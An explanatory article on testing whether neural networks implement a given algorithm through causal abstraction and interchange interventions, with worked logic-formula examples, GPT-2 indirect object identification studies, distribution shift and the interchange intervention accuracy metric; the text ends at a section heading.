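# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions: testing whether a model computes the same way on new inputs

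## What does it mean to compute the same answer in a different way?

Causal abstraction is a relation between a neural network and a small, readable algorithm that holds when the network carries out the algorithm's steps internally, rather than only producing the same outputs. Researchers test for it with interchange interventions, in which they copy part of the network's internal state from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks reach their outputs. Researchers run these tests on one set of inputs and would like to rely on the result for others, but the network can give right answers on the new inputs while computing them in a different way.

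### Activations and mechanisms

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers. Each later layer computes new numbers from the earlier ones by multiplying them by weights (numbers fixed by training) and applying a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives the output, which in a language model is a score for every word or word piece that might come next. The numbers in between are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with the input. Anyone who has the weights can read the activations or overwrite them in the middle of a run.

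Many of the experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Each head adds its result to a running vector that later layers take as input.

A mechanism is the series of steps that produces an output. It includes which intermediate quantities the network computes, what it computes them from, and how they feed into the answer. Behaviour is the map from inputs to outputs, and many mechanisms can share one behaviour. For example, suppose three statements o1, o2 and o3 are each true (T) or false (F). The AND-first formula, y = (o1 AND o2) OR o3, gives the same y for every input as the OR-first formula, y = (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3).

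| o1 | o2 | o3 | AND-first: o1 AND o2 | AND-first: y | OR-first: o1 OR o3 | OR-first: o2 OR o3 | OR-first: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| F | F | T | F | T | T | T | T |
| F | T | F | F | F | F | T | F |
| F | T | T | F | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | F | F | T | F | F |
| T | F | T | F | T | T | T | T |
| T | T | F | T | T | T | T | T |
| T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |

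The two columns for y agree in all eight rows, so no test that only supplies inputs and checks outputs can distinguish the formulas. Their intermediate values do differ. In the three rows where y is false, the AND-first formula's intermediate value is always false, while the OR-first formula has a different pair of values in each row. In the four rows where o3 is true, both of the OR-first formula's intermediate values are always true, while the AND-first formula's value still depends on whether o1 and o2 are both true.

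Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, tested this puzzle in a real network. They trained GPT-2 small on sequences of tokens to output the truth value of y, with o1, o2 and o3 standing for comparisons between tokens (o3, for instance, is true when two particular tokens are equal). Training used only inputs and final answers, so it favoured neither formula. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. Using interchange interventions, Li and colleagues located o1 AND o2 inside the network as a separate quantity, and concluded that the model computes the AND-first formula. This finding applies only to the copy they trained, since another training run might have produced the OR-first formula with the same accuracy, and the accuracy figure could not have been used to detect the difference.

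Networks trained on the same task can give the same answers but differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one element at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of internal units in each network that carries the odd-or-even value, meaning that copying in those units' activations from a run on another sequence makes the output follow that run more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Larger models differ too. Three language models from one family recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion weights needs exactly two attention heads to carry the answer, while the smaller and larger models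 need exactly three.

These counts show that the networks' machinery differs, but not that their algorithms do, because two networks could run the same algorithm with one using two units and the other three. The same work has a clearer example, a pair of four-unit networks built by hand. In one, every unit takes input from the other three. The other is a chain with no loops, in which each unit copies its predecessor. If we set the input, wait two steps and record the output, the two networks have identical probabilities for every result, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit can distinguish them, and even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network.

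How different two mechanisms are also depends on how finely we describe them. Modular addition works like arithmetic on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some networks that learn it turn each number into an angle, add the angles and convert the sum back into a number. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) called this procedure Clock and showed that other networks trained on the same task learn a qualitatively different one, which it called Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reanalyzed one of the Pizza networks. Its neurons, like those of a Clock network, respond to roughly evenly spaced groups of numbers, and the network combines several such groupings to identify the answer. This is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

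Clock and Pizza networks compute differently when described in terms of angles, but in the same way when described in terms of groupings. The comparison therefore depends on which algorithm is specified, and causal abstraction requires researchers to specify one before testing.

### Indirect object identification

Many of the experiments use a task in plain English called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model gets an unfinished sentence with two names, one of which occurs twice, and has to supply the other name. Here are two such sentences:

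> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to
>
> When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to

The right continuation of both is "Mary".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a three-step algorithm solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of the computation to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the steering signal consists mostly of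 a position, marking either the first or the second name in the sentence as the one to avoid. The network's intermediate quantity is therefore closer to a position than to a particular name.

Even here, one network computes the answer in more than one way. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that normally contribute little but start copying the name when the experimenter disables the regular copying heads. The computation also depends on the order of the names. When John comes first, Mary directly follows the word "and". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found that GPT-2 small has an internal feature that marks a name after "and", which helps the copying heads find Mary. When Mary comes first, this feature marks John instead, so it doesn't help. Earlier studies had grouped the two orders together.

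A fixed set of weights can hold several mechanisms, just as a fixed computer program can hold several branches. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how often this happens within what people call one task. They wrote variants of four tasks, including IOI, by changing the wording, the complexity (for example, three people instead of two) or the subject matter. For each variant they searched for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on that variant, then tested the circuit on a partner variant. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For IOI the counts were 3, 14 and 4.

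The 86 are hard to interpret, since one mechanism may contain the other. The 7 are better evidence for separate mechanisms, and all came from IOI or a task about which object is in which box. Addition and completing repeated sequences produced none, so a change in surface form does not necessarily change the mechanism, and researchers have to test whether it does.

### Trusted inputs and shifted inputs

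An input distribution specifies how often each input turns up. Flip a fair coin for each of o1, o2 and o3, and all eight rows of the table are equally common. Flip biased coins, and some rows become rare, but none disappears. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce at all, however rarely, and for both kinds of coin it is the full eight rows. (For inputs that vary continuously, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give the exact version: a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability.)

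If o1 and o2 are never true together, the last two rows drop out of the distribution, and y equals o3 in the six that remain. A network that copied o3 to its output would score 100% on this distribution, the same as a network that computed either formula. On the full table, the two formulas still agree in every row, but the copying network is wrong in exactly one, where o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false.

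Often they do not. Distribution shift, in the definition that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives, is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the test data. The same idea applies to verification. The trusted inputs are those on which researchers have checked their account of a mechanism, and the shifted inputs are the differently distributed ones to which they would like to extend it. The shift can take several forms:

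- Covariate shift: other inputs arrive, and the rule for the correct answer stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.
- Concept shift: the correct answer to an input changes. The sentence about Mary and John now calls for "John", because whoever scores the answers wants the repeated name.
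- Semantic shift: new kinds of input appear. In an example from Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a system trained on the ten categories of a standard photo collection receives butterflies, which belong to none of them.

Usage of "concept shift" and "semantic shift" varies. Hodge and colleagues treat the first as a form of the second, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) merges them into a single category. Distinguishing them is useful for questions about mechanism. Under concept shift, a network can run exactly as before and be wrong only because the correct answers have changed. Under semantic shift, the old algorithm may not apply to the input at all, as the IOI algorithm does not apply to a sentence without names.

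Covariate shift, seemingly the simplest of the three, is hard to establish for inputs outside the trusted support. Claiming that the correct rule has stayed the same there requires knowing what it was, and the trusted data contain no such inputs. Chen and Xia show that the usual measure of concept shift then becomes arbitrary, because the data do not determine the old rule in the region where it must be compared with the new one. They address this by comparing each new input mainly with old inputs close to it. Another remedy is to specify the rule independently of any data.

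*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) treats the task as a function, such as "output the non-repeated name", and a shift as a change to the prompts that leaves this function unchanged. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98% of ordinary IOI prompts with common American names correctly. Accuracy fell to 83% with the names of ancient Chinese poets, and to 71% when the sentence was recast as a short story followed by a question. Huang and colleagues picked changes that hurt accuracy, so these drops don't show how fragile the model is in general.

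The network's weights determine what it computes on inputs outside the trusted support, such as a poet's name, as completely as they do on "Mary". Anyone can run the network on such inputs and record the activations, but we lack evidence that the description still fits them.

The rest of the subject concerns whether a mechanism that researchers have identified on trusted inputs is still at work on shifted ones. This is useful to know in anomaly detection, which aims to flag inputs whose outputs look normal but are produced in an abnormal way. The model's accuracy on the shifted inputs doesn't settle the question. A different computation can produce the same right answers, just as the two formulas agree in every row of the table. The mechanism may also still be at work when the answer is wrong, since the heads that detect repetition may pick the wrong poet while every later step runs as before.

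## When does an algorithm count as a description of a network?

An algorithm describes how a network computes if changing a step inside the network has the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this criterion precise by treating both as causal models and specifying how to translate one into the other.

### Causal models and interventions

A deterministic causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and rules that compute each variable's value from the others, except for the inputs, which the experimenter supplies. The AND-first formula becomes a causal model with five variables: the inputs o1, o2 and o3; an intermediate variable a = o1 AND o2; and the output y = a OR o3.

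An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves every other rule unchanged. Suppose o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false, which makes a and y true. If we force a to be false, y becomes false too, but o1 and o2 stay true because forcing a variable affects only what the model computes from it. No input could produce this combination of values. Interventions can therefore distinguish formulas whose outputs agree on every input.

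A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the input numbers, the activations and the outputs, and its weights and non-linear functions define the rules. The same theory applies to brains, economies and the weather, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody can measure and set the variables of those systems as exactly as those of a network.

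### Two routes to the same result

A tiny network can compute the formula from inputs x1, x2 and x3, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron computes h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is z = h + x3, and a value above 0.5 means "true".

Comparing this network with the formula takes two translations. The state map, written τ (tau), turns a complete list of the network's values into a complete list of the algorithm's values. In this case x1, x2 and x3 become o1, o2 and o3, while h becomes a and z becomes y, with any value above 0.5 counting as true. The intervention map, ω (omega), turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, so that setting h to 0 becomes forcing a to be false. The central condition is then

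> τ(N(x, i)) = H(τ(x), ω(i))

where N(x, i) lists all the values in the network when it runs on input x under intervention i, and H does the same for the high-level model. On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention, and then run the high-level model. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes give the same values for every input and every permitted intervention, including the empty one, which changes nothing.

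For example, take x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, and set h to 0. The network's output is z = 0, which translates to "false". In the algorithm, a and o3 are now both false, so y is false as well.

Whether the algorithm counts as a description of the network can depend on which interventions are permitted. If x3 = 1 and we set h to −5, the network outputs −4, or "false", but the algorithm still outputs "true" because o3 is true. No input makes h negative, so we can reasonably exclude this intervention. Geiger and colleagues leave the translation undefined for activations that no input produces. Interchange interventions avoid the problem by taking each replacement value from a run on another input.

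### How the definition developed

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) states the condition for causal models in general and gives an example of a translation that fails. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but diet experiments gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite outcomes, so no rule can compute the effect on heart disease from the total alone.

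Their definition, called exact transformation, allows for random inputs, so the two routes must give the same probabilities. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart. If one low-level intervention extends another by forcing more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation or equal it. Exact transformations can also be chained, so if one model simplifies a second and the second simplifies a third, the first simplifies the third.

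Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this definition is too broad. If we permit only the empty intervention and give a single input probability 1, any two models are exact transformations of each other, even unrelated ones, because the state map can send every state of one model to the only state that occurs in the other. Beckers and Halpern first proposed requiring the condition to hold under every probability distribution over the inputs, which amounts to checking each input separately.

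A free choice of the intervention map can also let two models with different causal structures count as descriptions of each other. In another of their examples, x2 copies x1 in the first model, and the two variables are independent in the second. In the first model we may force only x1. In the second we may only force both variables together, to the same value. If we pair "force x1 to 1" with "force both to 1", each model satisfies the condition as a description of the other, although x1 causes x2 only in the first.

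Beckers and Halpern therefore derived ω from τ. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the low-level states compatible with the first to exactly the high-level states compatible with the second. In their example, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the high-level model records only each group's total. Forcing the votes of a whole group corresponds to forcing its total, but forcing one voter's vote has no high-level counterpart because it doesn't determine the total.

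They then defined two stricter relations. In a strong abstraction, every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. A constructive abstraction is a strong one in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. The description leaves out low-level variables that belong to no group. For example, kinetic and potential energy are not a constructive abstraction of an object's mass, velocity and height, because both energies depend on the mass. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive.

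*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied these definitions to neural networks, where the groups consist of neurons. As an example, Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has one intermediate variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. Their alignment assigns the first four neurons of the first hidden layer to one variable, the remaining four to the other, and the next layer to none.

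Trained networks seldom match an algorithm exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a distance between the results of the two routes. The largest distance over all permitted interventions and inputs is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact.

They also defined versions that average over inputs, or over the different ways of carrying out one high-level intervention. For example, we could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan hardly ever does this, so an average gives the case little weight, while a maximum gives it full weight. The choice also matters when we compare input distributions, because a maximum depends only on which inputs are in the set, while an average also depends on how often each occurs.

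### Variables spread over several neurons

Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of neurons for each variable in the algorithm, but networks often spread several variables over the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a network stores two bits in two neurons after a rotation by 20 degrees. When both bits are 1, the neurons hold about 1.28 and 0.60. Changing only one neuron would alter both bits, so to set the first bit to 0 and keep the second, we have to change both neurons, to about 0.34 and 0.94.

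Their theory therefore allows interventions that modify a variable's existing rule, as well as ones that replace it with a constant. The useful interventions behave as if they acted on separate variables, so two interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first.

In practice, researchers apply an invertible function to the activations, replace some of the resulting numbers and then undo the function. In the example, the function is a rotation back by 20 degrees. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls such a function an alignment map and proves that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm counts as a description of any network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The definition is therefore informative only if the map is restricted in some way.

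Geiger and colleagues also show that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Their example is a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Three neurons compute max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1) and x1 + x2, and the output is half their sum. We can drop the third neuron by computing x1 + x2 in the output rule instead. We then merge the other two neurons into one variable, and merge that variable's values until it records only which number is larger. The resulting algorithm compares the two numbers and outputs the larger.

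Geiger and colleagues present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network, but the last merge discards too much information. If we run the network on 3 and 5 but replace the values of the first two neurons with 8 and 0, their values for the inputs 10 and 2, the output is half of 8 + 0 + 8, which is 8. The corresponding change in the algorithm sets the variable to record that the first number is larger, so the output is 3. The algorithm's output is right for every pair of numbers, but the algorithm discards the size of the difference, which the network uses.

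Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, derive many of the existing definitions of causal abstraction from a single general one, but note that there is no consensus on which to use when. They also add a stricter definition, which requires each rule of the high-level model to match a piece of the low-level model. The older definitions compare only the effects of interventions on the model as a whole.

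### The same mechanism on two sets of inputs

All these definitions relate a network to an algorithm. To compare what one network does on two sets of inputs, trusted and shifted, we can keep the algorithm and the alignment fixed and change the inputs. The network uses the same mechanism on both sets, relative to that algorithm and alignment, if the central condition holds on each set and also when replacement values come from runs on the other set.

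The alignment has to stay fixed because a network could compute o1 AND o2 on both sets but store the result in different neurons for each, much as a program can contain two copies of a subroutine. Findings about one copy might not apply to the other.

Swaps between the sets are necessary because the same neuron can store the same variable in different codes. Suppose the tiny network has an extra input t, which is 0 on trusted inputs and 1 on shifted ones. The neuron now stores h + 10t, and the network subtracts 10t before computing its output. The neuron holds 0 for false and 1 for true on trusted inputs, and 10 for false and 11 for true on shifted inputs. One state map can cover all four values, and every swap within a set gives the predicted output.

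If we copy the 10, which stands for "false", into a trusted run with x3 = 0, the network and the algorithm give different answers. The network subtracts nothing because t is 0, so it outputs 10, which means "true", while the algorithm outputs "false".

A different alignment can succeed where this one failed. If the alignment map first subtracts 10t from the stored value, both sets have the same code and swaps between them succeed. A failed swap is therefore evidence against the particular pair of algorithm and alignment being tested, and whether the network has one mechanism or two depends on which alignment maps we accept.

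Adding inputs also adds interventions, because the new runs produce activations that the trusted runs never did. In the example, only the shifted inputs make the values 10 and 11 available. The criterion compares the network's output with the output that the algorithm predicts, not with the correct answer.

### How much detail should the algorithm have?

If the high-level model has only inputs and an output, it has no intermediate variables to intervene on, and the central condition only requires the right output for each input. Any two networks that always answer correctly then count as the same, even if one computes the AND-first formula and the other computes the OR-first formula. An experiment can also end up testing only whether outputs are correct. Researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps after which the network's output matches the predicted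 one. Geiger and colleagues note that this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy if the replacement values always come from a run on the same input.

Adding the variable a, which is o1 AND o2, distinguishes the two networks. Suppose a network passes on only the OR-first formula's two intermediate values, o1 OR o3 and o2 OR o3. When o3 is true, both values are true whatever o1 and o2 are, so no later part of the network can hold a.

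At the other extreme, we could make every activation a variable of the high-level model, so that the network is its own description. Two networks with slightly different weights would then count as different, but any single network would count as having the same mechanism on all inputs, because its weights never change. Whether a mechanism carries over to shifted inputs therefore has a trivial answer at both extremes, and only a description at an intermediate level can give an informative one.

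A variable's values also need the right level of detail. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of causation, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is too specific, since this wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. In the algorithm for the larger of two numbers, the variable is instead too coarse to predict what happens after a swap.

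### Several algorithms can fit one network

Even at a fixed level of detail, a network may have more than one description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list possible descriptions. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched this network for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of each of two XOR algorithms. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

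They also tried starting from parts of the network instead. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

Larger networks allowed more descriptions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect fits rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once lowered the number, but the decline levelled off after four functions. Counting every fit is infeasible for bigger networks, but in one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

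These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting descriptions, but if a network computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next, both descriptions are right. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the small amount of noise they added, so there are few ways to tell candidates apart. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms fit the same network perfectly.

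Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. The pragmatic reply is that a description is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network, even if another would do as well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which differ in what they take as basic but make the same predictions. Another reply is to prefer the simplest description, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They have more hope for stricter criteria. The full theory of causal abstraction requires an account of all the network's states and a causal reason for leaving out any component. The usual tests don't check these requirements.

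The pragmatic reply is weakest for shifted inputs, where two algorithms that agree on the trusted inputs can make different predictions. Researchers could test both algorithms on the shifted inputs if they knew of both, but they usually have only the one they thought of first.

### A description can name the wrong variable

A description can also pass every permitted test but be wrong about what causes the output. Suppose a network has two inputs, p and q, that are always equal in the trusted data. The network copies p into a neuron h, copies h to the output and ignores q. The high-level model copies its input to a middle variable, then copies that variable to its output. We align the high-level input with q, the middle variable with h and the high-level output with the network's output.

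All interventions on h succeed: setting h to 1 makes the output 1, and setting it to 0 makes the output 0, as the high-level model predicts. But the description identifies q as the cause of the output, even though q has no effect on it. If a shifted input has p = 1 and q = 0, the network outputs 1 and the description predicts 0.

If we limit the description to cases where p and q are equal, its predictions are correct, but it is still wrong about the cause, and anyone who tried to control the network by changing q would fail. The description is wrong about how the network handles even the trusted inputs. A separate problem is that a network may have a branch that only a new kind of input triggers, so no check on a limited set of inputs can rule out surprises elsewhere.

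The wrong description passes the test only because we never intervened on the inputs. Strong abstraction, as Beckers and Halpern define it, covers every high-level intervention, including those on the high-level input. If we start from p = q = 1 and set only q to 0, the network still outputs 1 but the high-level model predicts 0, so the alignment fails. This intervention requires running the network on a combination that never occurs among the trusted inputs. That is easy if researchers realize that p and q can differ, but in ordinary text they may not notice that two properties always occur together.

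*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) raises a more general problem. A causal model makes testable predictions only once we specify which real actions count as which interventions in the model. The paper imagines a scientist who predicts what will happen if a colleague intervenes on a quantity B. Whenever the result differs from her prediction, she replies that the colleague must have intervened on something else. By this standard, every model that fits the ordinary data passes every test. The paper proves that several attractive requirements for matching actions to interventions can't all be met without this kind of circular reasoning, so researchers who want to avoid it have to give up at least one of them.

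Overwriting an activation in a network is an exact operation, and the alignment determines which high-level intervention it corresponds to. If researchers choose a new alignment whenever a swap fails, no result can count against their algorithm. They can avoid this by choosing the alignment using some swaps and testing it on others. For shifted inputs, this means fixing the alignment before running the network on any of the test inputs.

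## How does an interchange intervention test that description?

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm and its alignment on two inputs at a time by copying an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on the other.

### The procedure

Each test needs a variable of the high-level model, a site (the part of the network that the alignment assigns to that variable) and two inputs. The base input is the one whose run we alter, and the source input supplies the replacement value. The test has five steps:

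1. Run the network on the source input and store the activation at the site.
2. Run the network on the base input as far as the site, and overwrite the activation there with the stored one.
3. Let the rest of the network run, and read its output.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model: compute the variable's value on the source input, force the variable to that value on the base input, and read the output.
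5. Compare the two outputs.

For example, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes a network that adds three digits. The high-level model adds the first two digits and then adds the third to their sum. If the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, copying the sum of the first two digits from the source run into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, and an output of 15 would mean it had produced the source's answer instead.

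The site's activation on the source input stands for the variable's value on that input, so researchers don't need to know in advance how the site encodes the variable. Geiger and colleagues define the translation from activations to values this way. They point out that no consistent translation exists if two inputs produce the same activation at the site but different values of the variable. In that case, the algorithm doesn't describe the network under that alignment.

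### One swap worked by hand

In the AND-first formula, a = o1 AND o2 and y = a OR o3, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Suppose the base input is (1, 0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1, 0). On the base, a and y are both 0. On the source, a is 1. Setting a to 1 on the base gives y = 1, so the algorithm predicts that the output will change from 0 to 1.

We can run this test on two networks that answer correctly on all eight inputs. One is the tiny network from before, whose neuron h stores a. The other computes the OR-first formula. Its neuron g1 stores o1 OR o3, its neuron g2 stores o2 OR o3, and its output is 1 only if both are 1. Suppose the alignment matches a to g1 in the OR-first network.

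| | Base (1, 0, 0) | Source (1, 1, 0) | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithm: y | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| AND-first network: h | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND-first network: output | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| OR-first network: g1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR-first network: g2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR-first network: output | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The AND-first network returns 1, as predicted. The OR-first network returns 0, because g1 is 1 on both inputs and the swap replaces a 1 with a 1. Geiger and colleagues describe this breakdown, in which the two inputs have the same activation at the site but different values of a.

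If the alignment had named g2 instead, the OR-first network would have passed, since setting g2 to 1 makes both neurons 1. But it would fail with the base (0, 1, 0) and the same source, where the algorithm again predicts 1 but g1 is 0 and swapping g2 can't change that. One successful swap is therefore only weak evidence of an exact match, which a single failure would rule out. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) likewise uses one failed swap, in a network with perfect accuracy, as a counterexample to constructive abstraction under the given alignment.

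### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks usually pass some swaps and fail others. For n pairs of a base b and a source s, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

> IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(b, site ← s) = H(b, variable ← s)]

where N(b, site ← s) is the network's output on b when the site takes its value from the run on s, translated into the algorithm's terms. H(b, variable ← s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs are equal and as 0 otherwise.

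*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the exact condition over every pair of base and source inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) relaxes this to an average, which Geiger and colleagues define relative to a probability distribution over the interventions. The same network and alignment can therefore have different IIAs on trusted and shifted inputs. When researchers can only sample pairs, the score is also an estimate with a margin of error.

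Researchers usually leave out inputs that the network answers wrongly. The high-level model solves the task by design, so a wrong answer from the network would count as a mismatch even without a swap. Li and colleagues use this filter to separate failures of the description from failures at the task. The score then covers only inputs that the network answers correctly, so it provides no information about how the network makes its mistakes.

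The filter may matter less when researchers use it to choose a site. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) trained a method for locating variables in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with and without the filter. The method scored 90.24% with the filter and 89.34% without it.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

Many swaps should leave the output unchanged, and a site that has no effect on the output passes all of them. Suppose o1, o2 and o3 are independent, fair coin flips in both the base and the source, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 equally likely pairs. Swapping the value of a changes the algorithm's output only if a differs between the two inputs and o3 is 0 in the base, because y is always 1 when o3 is 1.

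Of the 64 pairs, 12 are informative, meaning that the predicted output after the swap differs from the base's ordinary output. Six of these pair one of the three bases that have a = 0 and o3 = 0 with one of the two sources that have a = 1. The other six pair the base (1, 1, 0), which has a = 1 and o3 = 0, with one of the six sources that have a = 0. In the remaining 52 pairs, the predicted output is the same as the base's ordinary output, so a swap that has no effect scores 52/64, or 81.25%.

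Working through all 64 pairs for different sites gives these scores:

| What the swap replaces | IIA on all 64 pairs | IIA on the 12 informative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| h in the AND-first network | 100% | 100% |
| A neuron with no effect on the output | 81.25% | 0% |
| g1 in the OR-first network | 68.75% | 33.3% |
| Both g1 and g2 in the OR-first network | 62.5% | 75% |

Over all pairs, the useless neuron scores higher than g1, which takes part in the computation. Scoring only the informative pairs removes that advantage but inflates the last row's score. Replacing both g1 and g2 replaces all the information the OR-first network has about the base, so the output is the source's answer. That is also the predicted answer on most informative pairs, and it would have been on all of them if we had used only sources in which o3 is 0.

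The remaining 52 pairs reveal this kind of copying. With the base (0, 0, 1) and the source (0, 0, 0), a is 0 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 1, but replacing both neurons changes it to 0. Informative pairs test whether a site carries the variable, and the other pairs test whether it also carries something else. Reporting the two scores separately is therefore better than pooling them or dropping the uninformative pairs.

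The most demanding pairs have a predicted output that differs from both the base's answer and the source's, so the model can't produce it by ignoring the swap or repeating the source's answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) gives an example in which the language model Alpaca must output "Yes" if an amount of money lies within a price range and "No" otherwise. The base is $1.50 with the range $2.50 to $7.50, and the source is $9.50 with the range $3.50 to $8.50. Both amounts are outside their ranges, so both answers are normally "No". But the source amount is above its lower limit. If we copy only the result of that check into the base, where $1.50 is below the upper limit, the answer should become "Yes".

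*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) used only informative pairs. It tested whether language models work out an answer separately from choosing its wording, by swapping activations between prompts with different answer words. The predicted output was the source's answer in the base's words, and the score was the share of outputs that changed to it. For comparison, it ran the same swaps between prompts that both used the ordinary answer words.

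Such comparisons are necessary because the score expected by chance depends on the task. If there are only two possible outputs, the right output for an informative pair is always the one that differs from the base's answer. Random guessing would then score 50%, and damage that always flipped the output would score 100%. When a network adds three digits, there are 28 possible outputs, so a damaged network would seldom produce the right one by chance.

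The baseline also depends on the hypothesis. Li and colleagues started with a deliberately crude description of their network, in which y was the only variable besides the inputs, and found a site with an IIA of about 0.78. With fair, independent bits, a swap with no effect would score only 0.53 on this hypothesis, so the site clearly held something relevant. A site that held only o3 would score 13/16, or about 0.81, because the swap would fail only when a differs between the two inputs and o3 is 0 in the source.

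Li and colleagues found this pattern by sorting the inputs into groups whose members could exchange activations successfully. The variable *a* was always false in one group and always true in the other. Swaps nearly always worked within a group but often failed between groups. This division was not visible in the average of 0.78, and it showed that the description needed *a* as a separate variable.

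IIA also doesn't measure how strongly a swap pushes the output towards the predicted answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared swaps at sites found by training with swaps of the network's whole state. In 317 cases, both kinds of swap gave the predicted answer on every test pair, so accuracy could not show that the trained swap had a larger effect than the network's own state produced.

### What a complete pass proves

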